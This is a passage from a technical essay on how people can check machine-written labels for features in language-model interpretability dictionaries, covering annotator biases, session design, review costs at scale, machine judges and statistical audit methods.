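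The effect also occurs when people classify one item at a time, which is closer to checking labels. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, and the students knew this, they missed 51% of those images. Taking a majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate slightly, because the average student was wrong about these images more often than right.

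Something similar might happen when people confirm machine labels that are mostly right. The rare target would be a wrong label. If 100 of 1,000 labels were wrong and annotators missed them at the same rate as the students, annotators would approve 51 wrong labels, which would stay in the dictionary. Telling annotators that the labels are usually right could make misses more likely.

The opposite could also happen. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after each answer whether they were right, and feature reviewers rarely get such feedback. In some experiments without feedback, people sorting items into categories began to include more items in a category as it became rarer. A reviewer who seldom sees a wrong label might likewise become fussier and reject labels that are good enough.

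Showing people more targets can reduce misses. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, who received feedback on the third of the images that had known answers. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the other images. When they also made up 20% of the images with known answers, individuals missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. Raising that share to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms. This change raised the share of cancerous cells across all images only from 20% to 30%.

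In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search for two rare letters and mixed in extra displays that always contained one of them. Detection of the letter that appeared in most of the extra displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In feature review, planted wrong labels, which a team may already use to measure anchoring, could similarly help reviewers catch real mistakes, but they would need to resemble those mistakes.

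Epping and colleagues also corrected people's answers afterwards. Some participants gave a probability p that a cell was cancerous, and the researchers adjusted it to f using

ln(f ÷ (1 − f)) = α × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) + β

The researchers chose α and β to fit the images with known answers. With α = 1 and β = 1.1, for example, an answer of 30% becomes 56%, which moves it from "probably not" to "probably". Adjusting each person's answers separately raised misses to about 60% when 20% of the known images were cancerous. But when the researchers averaged nine adjusted answers and then adjusted the average, misses fell to about 9%, with only 3% false alarms. Feature reviewers could give the probability that a label is wrong, but a team would need enough features with agreed names to fit the formula.

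### Rapid answers

In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (2016), Krishna, Hata and colleagues made people work so fast that mistakes were inevitable, then corrected the mistakes with software. Workers watched a stream of images, each visible for a tenth of a second, and pressed a key when they saw, for example, a dog. They typically reacted about 0.4 seconds late, by which time several more images had passed. Each worker saw the images in a different order, so the software could identify which image most of them had reacted to.

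The researchers slowed the stream for text. The table compares rapid work with ordinary work at the worker's own pace.

| Task | Ordinary time per item | Rapid time per item | Ordinary recall | Rapid recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a concept in images | 1.7 s | 0.1 s | 96% | 81% |
| Finding positive tweets | 4.25 s | 0.25 s | 97% | 84% |
| Finding articles on a topic | 14.33 s | 2 s | 94% | 81% |

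The two methods had almost the same precision, but the rapid one took about a tenth as much total working time, even though it needed five workers per image or tweet instead of three. Two were enough for articles. Workers didn't report a significantly heavier workload with the rapid method.

However, the method failed at a tenth of a second per image when people had to react to images without a dog. Recall fell to 31%, and returned to 90% only when the researchers slowed the stream to half a second per image. People can spot a dog at a glance, but they have to look over the whole image to confirm that there isn't one.

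Checking a feature's label is probably more like the harder version, since the annotator has to notice that some of the passages don't fit. The lower recall would also do more harm, because a wrong label that an annotator misses stays in the dictionary. Krishna and colleagues could accept missing some dogs because there were always more pictures to label. Rapid answers seem better suited to simpler jobs, such as picking out short passages that mention a contract.

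### Breaks

The evidence on breaks is mostly about whether people keep working. In *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues found that short breaks made crowdworkers significantly more likely to continue when a batch took hours. This doesn't show that breaks improved their answers.

*Conversation Workflows with Micro-breaks in Conversational Crowdsourcing* reports slightly better work when a chatbot offered breaks, but its two experiments had only ten participants each. Participants took fewer breaks than they said they wanted. Hata and colleagues cite earlier research in which people misjudged how much rest they needed. Leaving breaks entirely to the annotator may therefore not work well.

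Some projects limit how long annotators work at a time and how much they label in a day. For *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a collection of 3,000 labelled memes in Bangla, annotators worked for 45 to 50 minutes at a time, with compulsory breaks of 10 to 15 minutes. They labelled about 40 to 50 memes a day because, in a trial, they had reported paying less attention beyond that number. The project didn't compare this schedule with any other.

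### Hard questions one after another

Active learning can make a session harder. Uncertainty sampling picks cases that are often ambiguous to people too, and the questions get harder as the model learns the easy ones.

The income experiment by Ghai and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. Participants who saw no predictions from the model correctly answered 66.7% of the questions chosen by a model at an early stage of training and 54.2% of those chosen at a late stage. Guessing would get half of them right. The group was small, but tiredness can't easily explain the drop, because the researchers balanced the order, so some participants answered the late-stage questions first.

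In an ordinary project, the harder questions would always come later. A team that saw accuracy fall from 67% to 54% might blame fatigue and send its annotators home, when the selection rule had caused the drop.

Most active learning methods ignore fatigue, since they assume an annotator who, as Herde and colleagues put it, "never gets tired". The method in *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) accounts for fatigue when choosing who should answer, but its annotators are simulated. The researchers chose how much the annotators get worse after every 50 answers, such as 2%, so the results can't show how quickly real people tire.

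A constant stream of questions may also narrow people's attention. Ghai and colleagues describe experiments by Cakmak and colleagues in which a robot learned by asking people questions. When the questions never stopped, people became less aware of the situation. Later robots asked only under certain conditions, for example after a person had given an uninformative label. An annotator who only answers one query after another might similarly fail to notice that five features in a row had the same faulty label.

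For features, the selection rule has the advantage of raising the share of wrong labels among those the annotator reviews, so they are no longer rare. Including easy features gives the annotator some relief, but too many would make wrong labels rare again.

### A 60-minute session

The following plan tries to balance these problems. It is untested, and it assumes that each feature takes 75 seconds.

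| Minutes | Features | What the annotator reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 4 | Features with agreed names, two with right labels and two with wrong ones; the correct answer appears after each |
| 5–30 | 20 | 10 hard features, 6 easy ones and 4 that will return later |
| 30–35 | None | Break away from the screen |
| 35–60 | 20 | 10 new hard features, 6 new easy ones and the 4 from before |

The selection rule supplies the hard features. The easy features have labels that accurately predict where they fire. Hard and easy features are mixed, with no more than three hard ones in a row. If half the labels on the hard and repeated features were wrong, and one in 20 on the easy ones, just over a third of the labels in each 25-minute block would be wrong.

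The session covers 36 new features, and the other 8 of its 44 reviews go to checking the annotator. The four returning features make it possible to separate a change in the annotator from a change in difficulty, because the evidence is the same both times. Let A be the number of answers that change from "reject" to "approve", R the number that change from "approve" to "reject", and n the number of repeats. Then

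inconsistency = (A + R) ÷ n

drift towards approval = (A − R) ÷ n

Suppose an annotator reviews 40 features twice each over ten sessions. Nine answers change to "approve" and one changes to "reject". Inconsistency is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%, and drift toward approval is (9 − 1) ÷ 40, or 20 percentage points. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. A split at least as uneven as seven to three would occur 34% of the time, so seven to three would be poor evidence of drift. One session has only four repeats, which is too few to judge an annotator.

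Annotators may remember their answers from half an hour earlier, which would hide some of the drift. A team can reduce this problem, and detect slower changes, by also repeating features from several weeks before. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend a similar check, in which annotators relabel a few items from their training at the start of every batch.

When an annotator judges the same label twice and gives different answers, the repeat can't show which answer was right. An annotator who approves more labels later in the session may have become careless, or may have realised that they were being too strict. Placing a few features with agreed names near the end, without showing the answers, would help tell which. If the annotator has become careless, the team can keep the answers from before the break and have someone else check the later approvals.

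## How far human review extends to large models

At the pace of that 60-minute session, which covers 36 new features, one annotator would need about 27,800 hours for a million features. Without the break and the repeats, at one minute per feature, the total falls to 16,667 hours, or a little over eight working years of 2,000 hours each. If five people independently review every feature, it rises to about 42 working years.

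### How large dictionaries have become

A larger model doesn't necessarily have a larger dictionary. *From Input to Output* used a dictionary released in 2026 with about 32,000 features for one layer of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Meng and colleagues used dictionaries from Gemma Scope 2, a 2025 collection that covers models of up to 27 billion parameters. These dictionaries have about 262,000 features for one layer. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, used a set of 2.5 million features for all of Gemma-2-2B. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues reported dictionaries of up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

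The table shows the working years needed at one minute per answer.

| Dictionary | Features | One answer each | Five answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, one layer | 32,000 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B, one layer | 262,000 | 2.2 | 11 |
| Gemma-2-2B, whole model | 2.5 million | 21 | 104 |
| 18-layer research model, whole model | 10 million | 83 | 417 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, whole model | 30 million | 250 | 1,250 |

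All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and there is good reason to make dictionaries even larger. Ameisen and colleagues replaced part of the 18-layer model with the features they had found and checked whether its most likely next token stayed the same. They excluded the easiest prompts from the test. With their largest dictionary, the token stayed the same on only half of the remaining prompts, and with smaller dictionaries it did so on even fewer.

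### What 137 crowdworkers managed

*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the larger crowdsourcing campaigns on features inside a model. The campaign aimed to find which of an image classifier's features were spurious, meaning that they helped the classifier recognise a class without being part of the object. For instance, a feature that responds to water helps with otters but fails when an otter is on land.

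Whether a classifier should rely on a feature depends on the class. One feature responded to flowers, which the classifier should use to recognize a daisy but not a monarch butterfly. The classifier has 2,048 features in its last layer before the output and 1,000 classes, so there are about two million feature-class pairs to judge. Wang and colleagues kept only the five features that contributed most to each class, measuring contribution as a feature's average activation multiplied by its weight in the final layer. An earlier project had covered 232 classes, which left 768 classes and 3,840 pairs.

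For each pair of class and feature, workers saw the five images of the class that activated the feature most. Each image came with a heat map and an altered copy that exaggerated whatever the feature responded to. The workers decided whether the feature was responding to part of the main object, a separate object or the background. The researchers counted a feature as spurious for that class if most workers chose a separate object or the background.

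The 137 workers completed about 140 tasks each, which works out to five answers per pair. At $0.10 per task, the answers cost about $1,900. Workers earned about $8 an hour on average, so a task took roughly 45 seconds and the campaign took about 240 hours of work. The workers identified 468 spurious pairs, or 12% of the total.

In another round, five workers per pair checked whether each feature kept responding to the same thing across a wider range of images. These images came from the 20% of the class's images that activated the feature most. Of all 5,000 pairs, including those from the earlier project, 4,763 passed. This round did not test the other 80% of images, where a feature might respond to something else.

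The answers were also useful for studying other models. Wang and colleagues used the spurious features to sort each class's images, then compared the accuracy of 89 other models on images with and without the misleading cues. The models tended to depend heavily on such cues for the same classes (the average r² between two models was 0.69). The researchers concluded that this dependence comes more from the training data than from the way a model is trained. If something similar holds for language models, a team wouldn't have to start its review from scratch with every new model. It would still need to match old features to new ones, a step this study avoided by reusing the sorted images.

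At the same price, five answers about each of 30 million features would cost $15 million. A large AI company could pay that, but naming a feature is much harder than choosing between "object" and "background", and a new dictionary would need new names. Machine labels are also far cheaper. Paulo and colleagues estimate that they cost $200 per million features, compared with $500,000 for the crowd. Machines therefore write nearly all the labels, and more recent work has also given them some of the researchers' other tasks.

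### Machine annotation of attribution graphs

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) say in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that annotating an attribution graph takes a researcher one to two hours. Birardi says it takes someone experienced about two hours. Both figures are rough estimates from people in the field, not measured times.

Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini both label and group the features. It describes each feature using five passages that activate it and the words that the feature makes more or less likely. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, leaving out any that seem irrelevant to the prompt, and adds the remaining features in batches of 50. A final pass merges groups that mean the same thing and drops those that don't help explain the output. This costs about $0.05 for a graph of 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for one of about 585.

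The researchers compared machine-made groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs, using two tests scored by a language model. Both tests start from a short description of a group. In the feature test, the language model must pick which one of ten features belongs to the group. In the text test, it must pick which five of ten passages activate the group's features.

| Who made the groups | Feature test | Text test | Features per group |
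|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Machine, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Machine, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |

The feature test probably favours the machine. It uses machine-written descriptions of the features, which the machine also used to form its groups, whereas people worked from the underlying evidence. The test's wrong options are features that were left ungrouped. In a human-annotated graph, some of these may belong to the group being tested, because people grouped only 34 features per graph on average and may have stopped before reaching them. People and the machine did equally well on the text test, which is fairer.

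Patel and colleagues also used 100 prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", where the model should represent Texas before answering Austin. The pipeline found a group for the unnamed state or country in 97 cases. The researchers examined the other three and found that the pipeline had missed the relevant features in two, while the third graph had none. Because they knew what a good annotation should contain, they could concentrate on the failures.

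In an open-ended search, the researchers ran the pipeline on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences without knowing what to look for, and GPT-5.4 rated each graph for signs of unexpected or multi-step computation. The researchers reviewed the ten most promising graphs and found two interesting ones. In one, the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. The model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead.

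Annotating 1,000 graphs by hand would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours. The machine annotation cost roughly $50, and people had ten graphs to read. The study doesn't report a check of even a sample of the other 990, so what the search missed is unknown.

The pipeline did badly on arithmetic. Earlier research had found that language models add numbers in two parallel ways, with some features computing the last digit and others estimating the size of the answer. Patel and colleagues annotated about 200 addition problems and had a language model classify the names of the resulting 1,885 groups. Only 12 names described any step of the calculation. Most described visible parts of the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign, and many of the rest indicated only that the model was about to produce a number.

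These groups still scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test. A group called "plus sign" can be consistent without explaining anything about how the model adds. The researchers noticed the problem because they already knew how the model did the sum. With an unfamiliar behaviour, a person would have to ask whether the groups together explain it, which neither test measures.

Birardi groups features by how they behave when the prompt changes. A language model suggests concepts and writes variations of the original prompt, and fixed rules then sort the features. A feature that peaks on the same word every time goes into a different category from one that fires on "is" just before the answer. Measuring the activations for 40 features and five variations takes 10 to 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. A person still has to check the variations, and Birardi set the rules' thresholds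 by hand.

Birardi tested this on only five prompts. The simpler graphs also leave more out. On average, the share of the prompt's influence on the answer that passed through the selected features fell from 70% to 54%. The method also found no valid groups for a French prompt when the variations were in English. A reviewer given a simple graph after a few minutes may not realise how much of the behaviour is missing.

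The choice of unit also affects how much work is left for people. When Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on individual neurons, it could group only 22% of them, compared with 60% of the learned features. They needed 148 neurons per graph to get about as many grouped units as from 45 features. This doesn't fit easily with Cammarata's estimate that most neurons have one main job, although a neuron with a clear job could still be irrelevant to a particular prompt.

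### Agents that test their own labels

Agents can test one-shot labels before a person sees them. The agent in *SAGE* reads ten top-activating passages, proposes four labels, and for each one writes a new text that should activate the feature if the label is right. It runs the text through the model and checks the feature's activation. Depending on the result, it accepts the label, rejects it, narrows or widens it, or tries another text. It can accept more than one label if the feature responds to several things.

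One feature was already labeled "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the label to "can't".

The researchers tested the agent on 120 features from three language models. They compared its labels with those from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and machine-written descriptions of them. Text written from the agent's labels activated the feature more often in all 12 layers tested. In the deepest layer of GPT-OSS-20B, the rate was 67%, compared with 12% for Neuronpedia's labels. The agent practises this task while refining a label, so a large gain is expected. The gains were smaller when the task was to predict activations on other text, and one layer showed no gain. Some results were still poor in absolute terms. In the deepest layer of Qwen3-4B, text written from the agent's labels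 activated the feature only 28% of the time.

Agents, like people, are better suited to a short list of features than to a whole dictionary, because they use many tokens on each feature. *From Input to Output* measured *SAGE*'s use at about 800,000 tokens per feature, and its own agent used slightly fewer. Paulo and colleagues' one-shot method uses about 1,300 tokens of examples. Running an agent like *SAGE* on a million features would take some 800 billion tokens.

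The agent in *From Input to Output* also recorded the changes that had repaired faulty descriptions and reused them on later features. On 50 features set aside for testing, the share that passed all its checks rose from 58% to 92% after it had worked on 120 others, with most of the gain coming from the first 20. Human corrections might be reusable in the same way. If a lawyer explains why "legal language" was too broad for feature 20,417, that explanation could go into the instructions for labelling other features. The experiment used only the agent's own revisions, so the value of human corrections is still untested.

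The same study shows that a single label is often not enough to describe a feature. It gave separate descriptions of what activates a feature and what the feature makes the model more likely to write. Of 215 features with good descriptions of both, 71% had two descriptions with different meanings. One feature responded to tourism and made the model more likely to write the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Anyone planning to switch this feature off would need to check both descriptions, which could double the reviewing time for features that a team intends to edit.

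### How well people have checked the machine judges

Machine judges score most of these labels, so the scores' reliability depends on how accurate the judges are. The studies that check these judges against people are small. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5 mini with three annotators on 30 features, and *From Input to Output* compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro with two researchers on 40 features.

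The 97.3% agreement between people and the machine in the study by Jin and colleagues is less impressive than it looks. If 5 of the 15 passages shown for a feature activate it, someone who answers no for every passage is right 67% of the time.

The scores for whole features agreed less well, and their correlation with the machine's scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 depending on the annotator. A match of 97.3% leaves about 12 disagreements among an annotator's 450 predictions, and each can move a feature's score by nearly 7 percentage points. That is enough to change the ranking when most features have similar scores, which they probably did here because the average in the main experiments was about 92%. The judge is therefore safer for comparing the averages of two dictionaries than for deciding which individual labels a person should review.

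Jin and colleagues also rescored the labels with the larger GPT-5, whose scores correlated with GPT-5 mini's at 0.81 to 0.94. Two models from one company may well make the same mistakes, so their agreement adds little to the evidence from people.

In *From Input to Output*, one researcher and the machine agreed on 38 of 40 features. With so few features, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 99%. The machine verdicts also depended on which model gave them. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged the same kind of description for the larger set of 250 features, it agreed with DeepSeek on only 80% of the pass-or-fail decisions.

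Two machines agreed less often than a machine and a person, probably because of how the features were chosen. The human sample deliberately included low, middle and high scores, and features at either end are easy to agree about. In the full set, the average score was exactly at the pass mark, so many decisions could go either way. If the team intends to use the judge for borderline decisions, a human check should include plenty of borderline cases.

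Good results on one dictionary also don't guarantee good labels on another. In an informal test in 2026, a language model labelled 40 features from a 262,000-feature dictionary for Gemma 3 27B, using the five strongest examples of each. A second model, given the labels, did little better than chance at picking out each feature's next ten strongest examples from among unrelated passages. One label was about Redbubble, a website for selling printed designs. It fitted the top three examples, but lower-ranked ones included a software release note and an article about a bandit.

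Labels written from so few examples may have been too narrow, the features may have had no describable meaning, or the judge may have made mistakes. The score doesn't show which of these happened, but a person could probably find out in an afternoon by reading the examples for all 40 features. Meng and colleagues also found that the labels on Neuronpedia varied substantially in reliability, and had a language model filter them before using them as training data.

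### Auditing a dictionary by sample

A team can find out how many of its machine labels are right without reading most of them. The number of random checks needed is

checks = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

where p is the true share of correct labels, the margin is the error the team can accept, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The worst case is p = 0.5. For a margin of 3 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,070 checks. If about 90% of the labels are right, 384 checks are enough.

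The formula doesn't include the size of the dictionary, so a sample of 1,070 is as informative about 30 million features as about 262,000, just as an opinion poll doesn't need more people in a large country than in a small one. At one minute each, the checks take 18 hours, and at ten minutes each they take about a month of one person's working time. Having careful people check 1,070 labels slowly is therefore better than having hurried people check 10,000. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't help if reviewers approve wrong labels because they saw the labels first.

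The team needs more checks if it wants separate accuracy estimates for each layer, language or subject. Estimating accuracy to within 3 percentage points for each of the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B would take about 66,000 checks.

The team also has to decide where to sample features from. A random sample from the dictionary measures the share of all labels that are wrong, while a sample from the attribution graphs researchers have used measures how often they run into a wrong label. If rarely used features have the worst labels, the second error rate could be much lower than the first.

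Finding a rare kind of mistake takes a larger sample. If it affects a share s of the features, the chance of meeting it at least once in n random checks is

chance = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Reviewers need to check about 3,000 features to have a 95% chance of finding a mistake that affects one feature in a thousand. If they recognise the mistake only half the time, they need to check about 6,000.

The number of random checks needed to find a labelling fault depends on the size of the dictionary when the fault affects a fixed number of features, but not when it affects a fixed share of them. If one feature in a thousand is affected, 3,000 checks are enough whether the dictionary has a million features or 30 million. If exactly 100 features are affected, such as those connected with one dangerous chemical, finding at least one of them takes about 30,000 checks in the smaller dictionary and about 900,000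 in the larger. A random audit is a poor way to find such a fault. The team would do better to search for the subject directly, or to run prompts about it and examine which features respond.

### Correcting a machine judge with a few human answers

An audit by people alone ignores the millions of verdicts that a machine judge can provide. Those verdicts may be biased, but a random sample of human answers can measure the bias and remove it. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. With 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, the estimate is

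corrected share = machine's average over all features + average of (human verdict − machine verdict) over the checked features

Suppose a machine judge approves 85% of a million labels. People then check 1,000 labels at random, without seeing the machine's verdicts. They reject 90 that the machine approved and approve 20 that it rejected. The average difference is (20 − 90) ÷ 1,000, or −7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is that people would approve 78% of the million labels.

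The machine's million verdicts alone would give a figure with a margin of less than 0.1 points, but that figure would be 7 points too high. The human answers alone would give the right figure, with a margin of about 2.6 points. Combining the two reduces the margin to about 2.0 points, so 1,000 human answers with the machine's verdicts give about the same precision as 1,600 human answers alone.

The gain depends on how often the two agree. If they disagreed on 30% of the labels, the correction would vary so much from one label to another that the combined estimate would be less precise than the human answers alone. A later version of the method avoids this by giving the machine's verdicts less weight when they are a poor guide. With the best weight, the number of human checks needed is approximately

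checks with the machine = checks without it × (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between human and machine verdicts. If r were 0.74, the average that Jin and colleagues found for feature scores, the 1,070 checks would fall to about 480. At 0.63 they would fall to about 640, and at 0.86 to about 280. These are useful savings, but a judge that matches people's predictions 97% of the time might lead a team to expect far more.

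Active statistical inference, which Zrnic and Candès proposed in 2024, also chooses which labels people check. Each label gets a probability of selection, and labels on which the machine is more likely to be wrong get a higher one. The formula becomes

corrected share = average over all features of [machine verdict + (human verdict − machine verdict) ÷ probability of selection]

with the part after the plus sign left out for labels that nobody checked. Dividing by the probability makes up for the uneven selection, much as the weights did in the importance sampling of images.

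In an invented example, the judge is confident about 900,000 labels and wrong about 2% of them. It is unsure about the other 100,000 and wrong about 40% of those. With 1,000 human checks, the best plan assigns about 330 to the unsure labels, which make up a tenth of the dictionary. This reduces the margin of error from about 1.5 points with purely random checks to about 1.2, the same improvement as making 60% more random checks.

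Ordinary uncertainty sampling would use all 1,000 checks on the unsure labels and reveal none of the 18,000 mistakes among the confident ones. This method gives every label some chance of being checked. A mistake found among the confident labels counts about four and a half times as much as one found among the unsure labels, because it represents more unchecked labels.

Both methods treat the human answer as the truth. If reviewers see the machine's verdict and defer to it, the average difference shrinks towards zero and the machine's bias stays in the result. The methods also estimate only an overall share. After learning that 78% of a million labels are right, the team still can't identify most of the roughly 220,000 wrong ones.

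Jin and colleagues and *From Input to Output* both used human answers to show that a machine judge was acceptable, then reported the judge's scores. If people had reviewed a few hundred randomly chosen features instead of 30 or 40, their answers could also have been used to correct those scores and calculate a margin of error.

### Which human tasks grow with the model

| Human task | What determines the amount of work |
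|---|---|
| Naming or confirming every feature | The number of features |
| Finding a fault that affects a fixed number of features | The number of features |
| Estimating accuracy for each layer | The number of layers |
| Explaining particular outputs | The number of outputs and the length of the prompts |
| Estimating overall accuracy | The margin of error |
| Validating a machine judge | How many judges, dictionaries and kinds of question there are |

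Only the first two tasks grow in direct proportion to the size of the dictionary, and they are the ones people can't complete for a large model. The work of explaining an output grows more slowly. Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries with as many as 30 million features, but only about a hundred were active on each token. A longer prompt therefore adds more to the reviewer's work than a larger dictionary does, at least before features are pruned by effect.

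Estimating overall accuracy and validating a judge require a manageable number of human checks at any size, but a team has to repeat both. The near-chance scores on Gemma 3 27B suggest that a new model, dictionary or labelling method can invalidate the old result. A developer that releases four models a year, each with one dictionary and one judge, would need about 4,300 checks a year at the 3-point margin. These would take less than two working weeks at one minute per check and about 18 weeks at ten minutes.

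The time per check may also rise, because a more capable model may have more features that only a specialist can assess. Anyone can judge whether a feature responds to water, but checking a label about contract law requires a lawyer. A random sample of 1,070 features would then contain a few from each of many fields, so the team would need many more kinds of expert to do the same number of checks.
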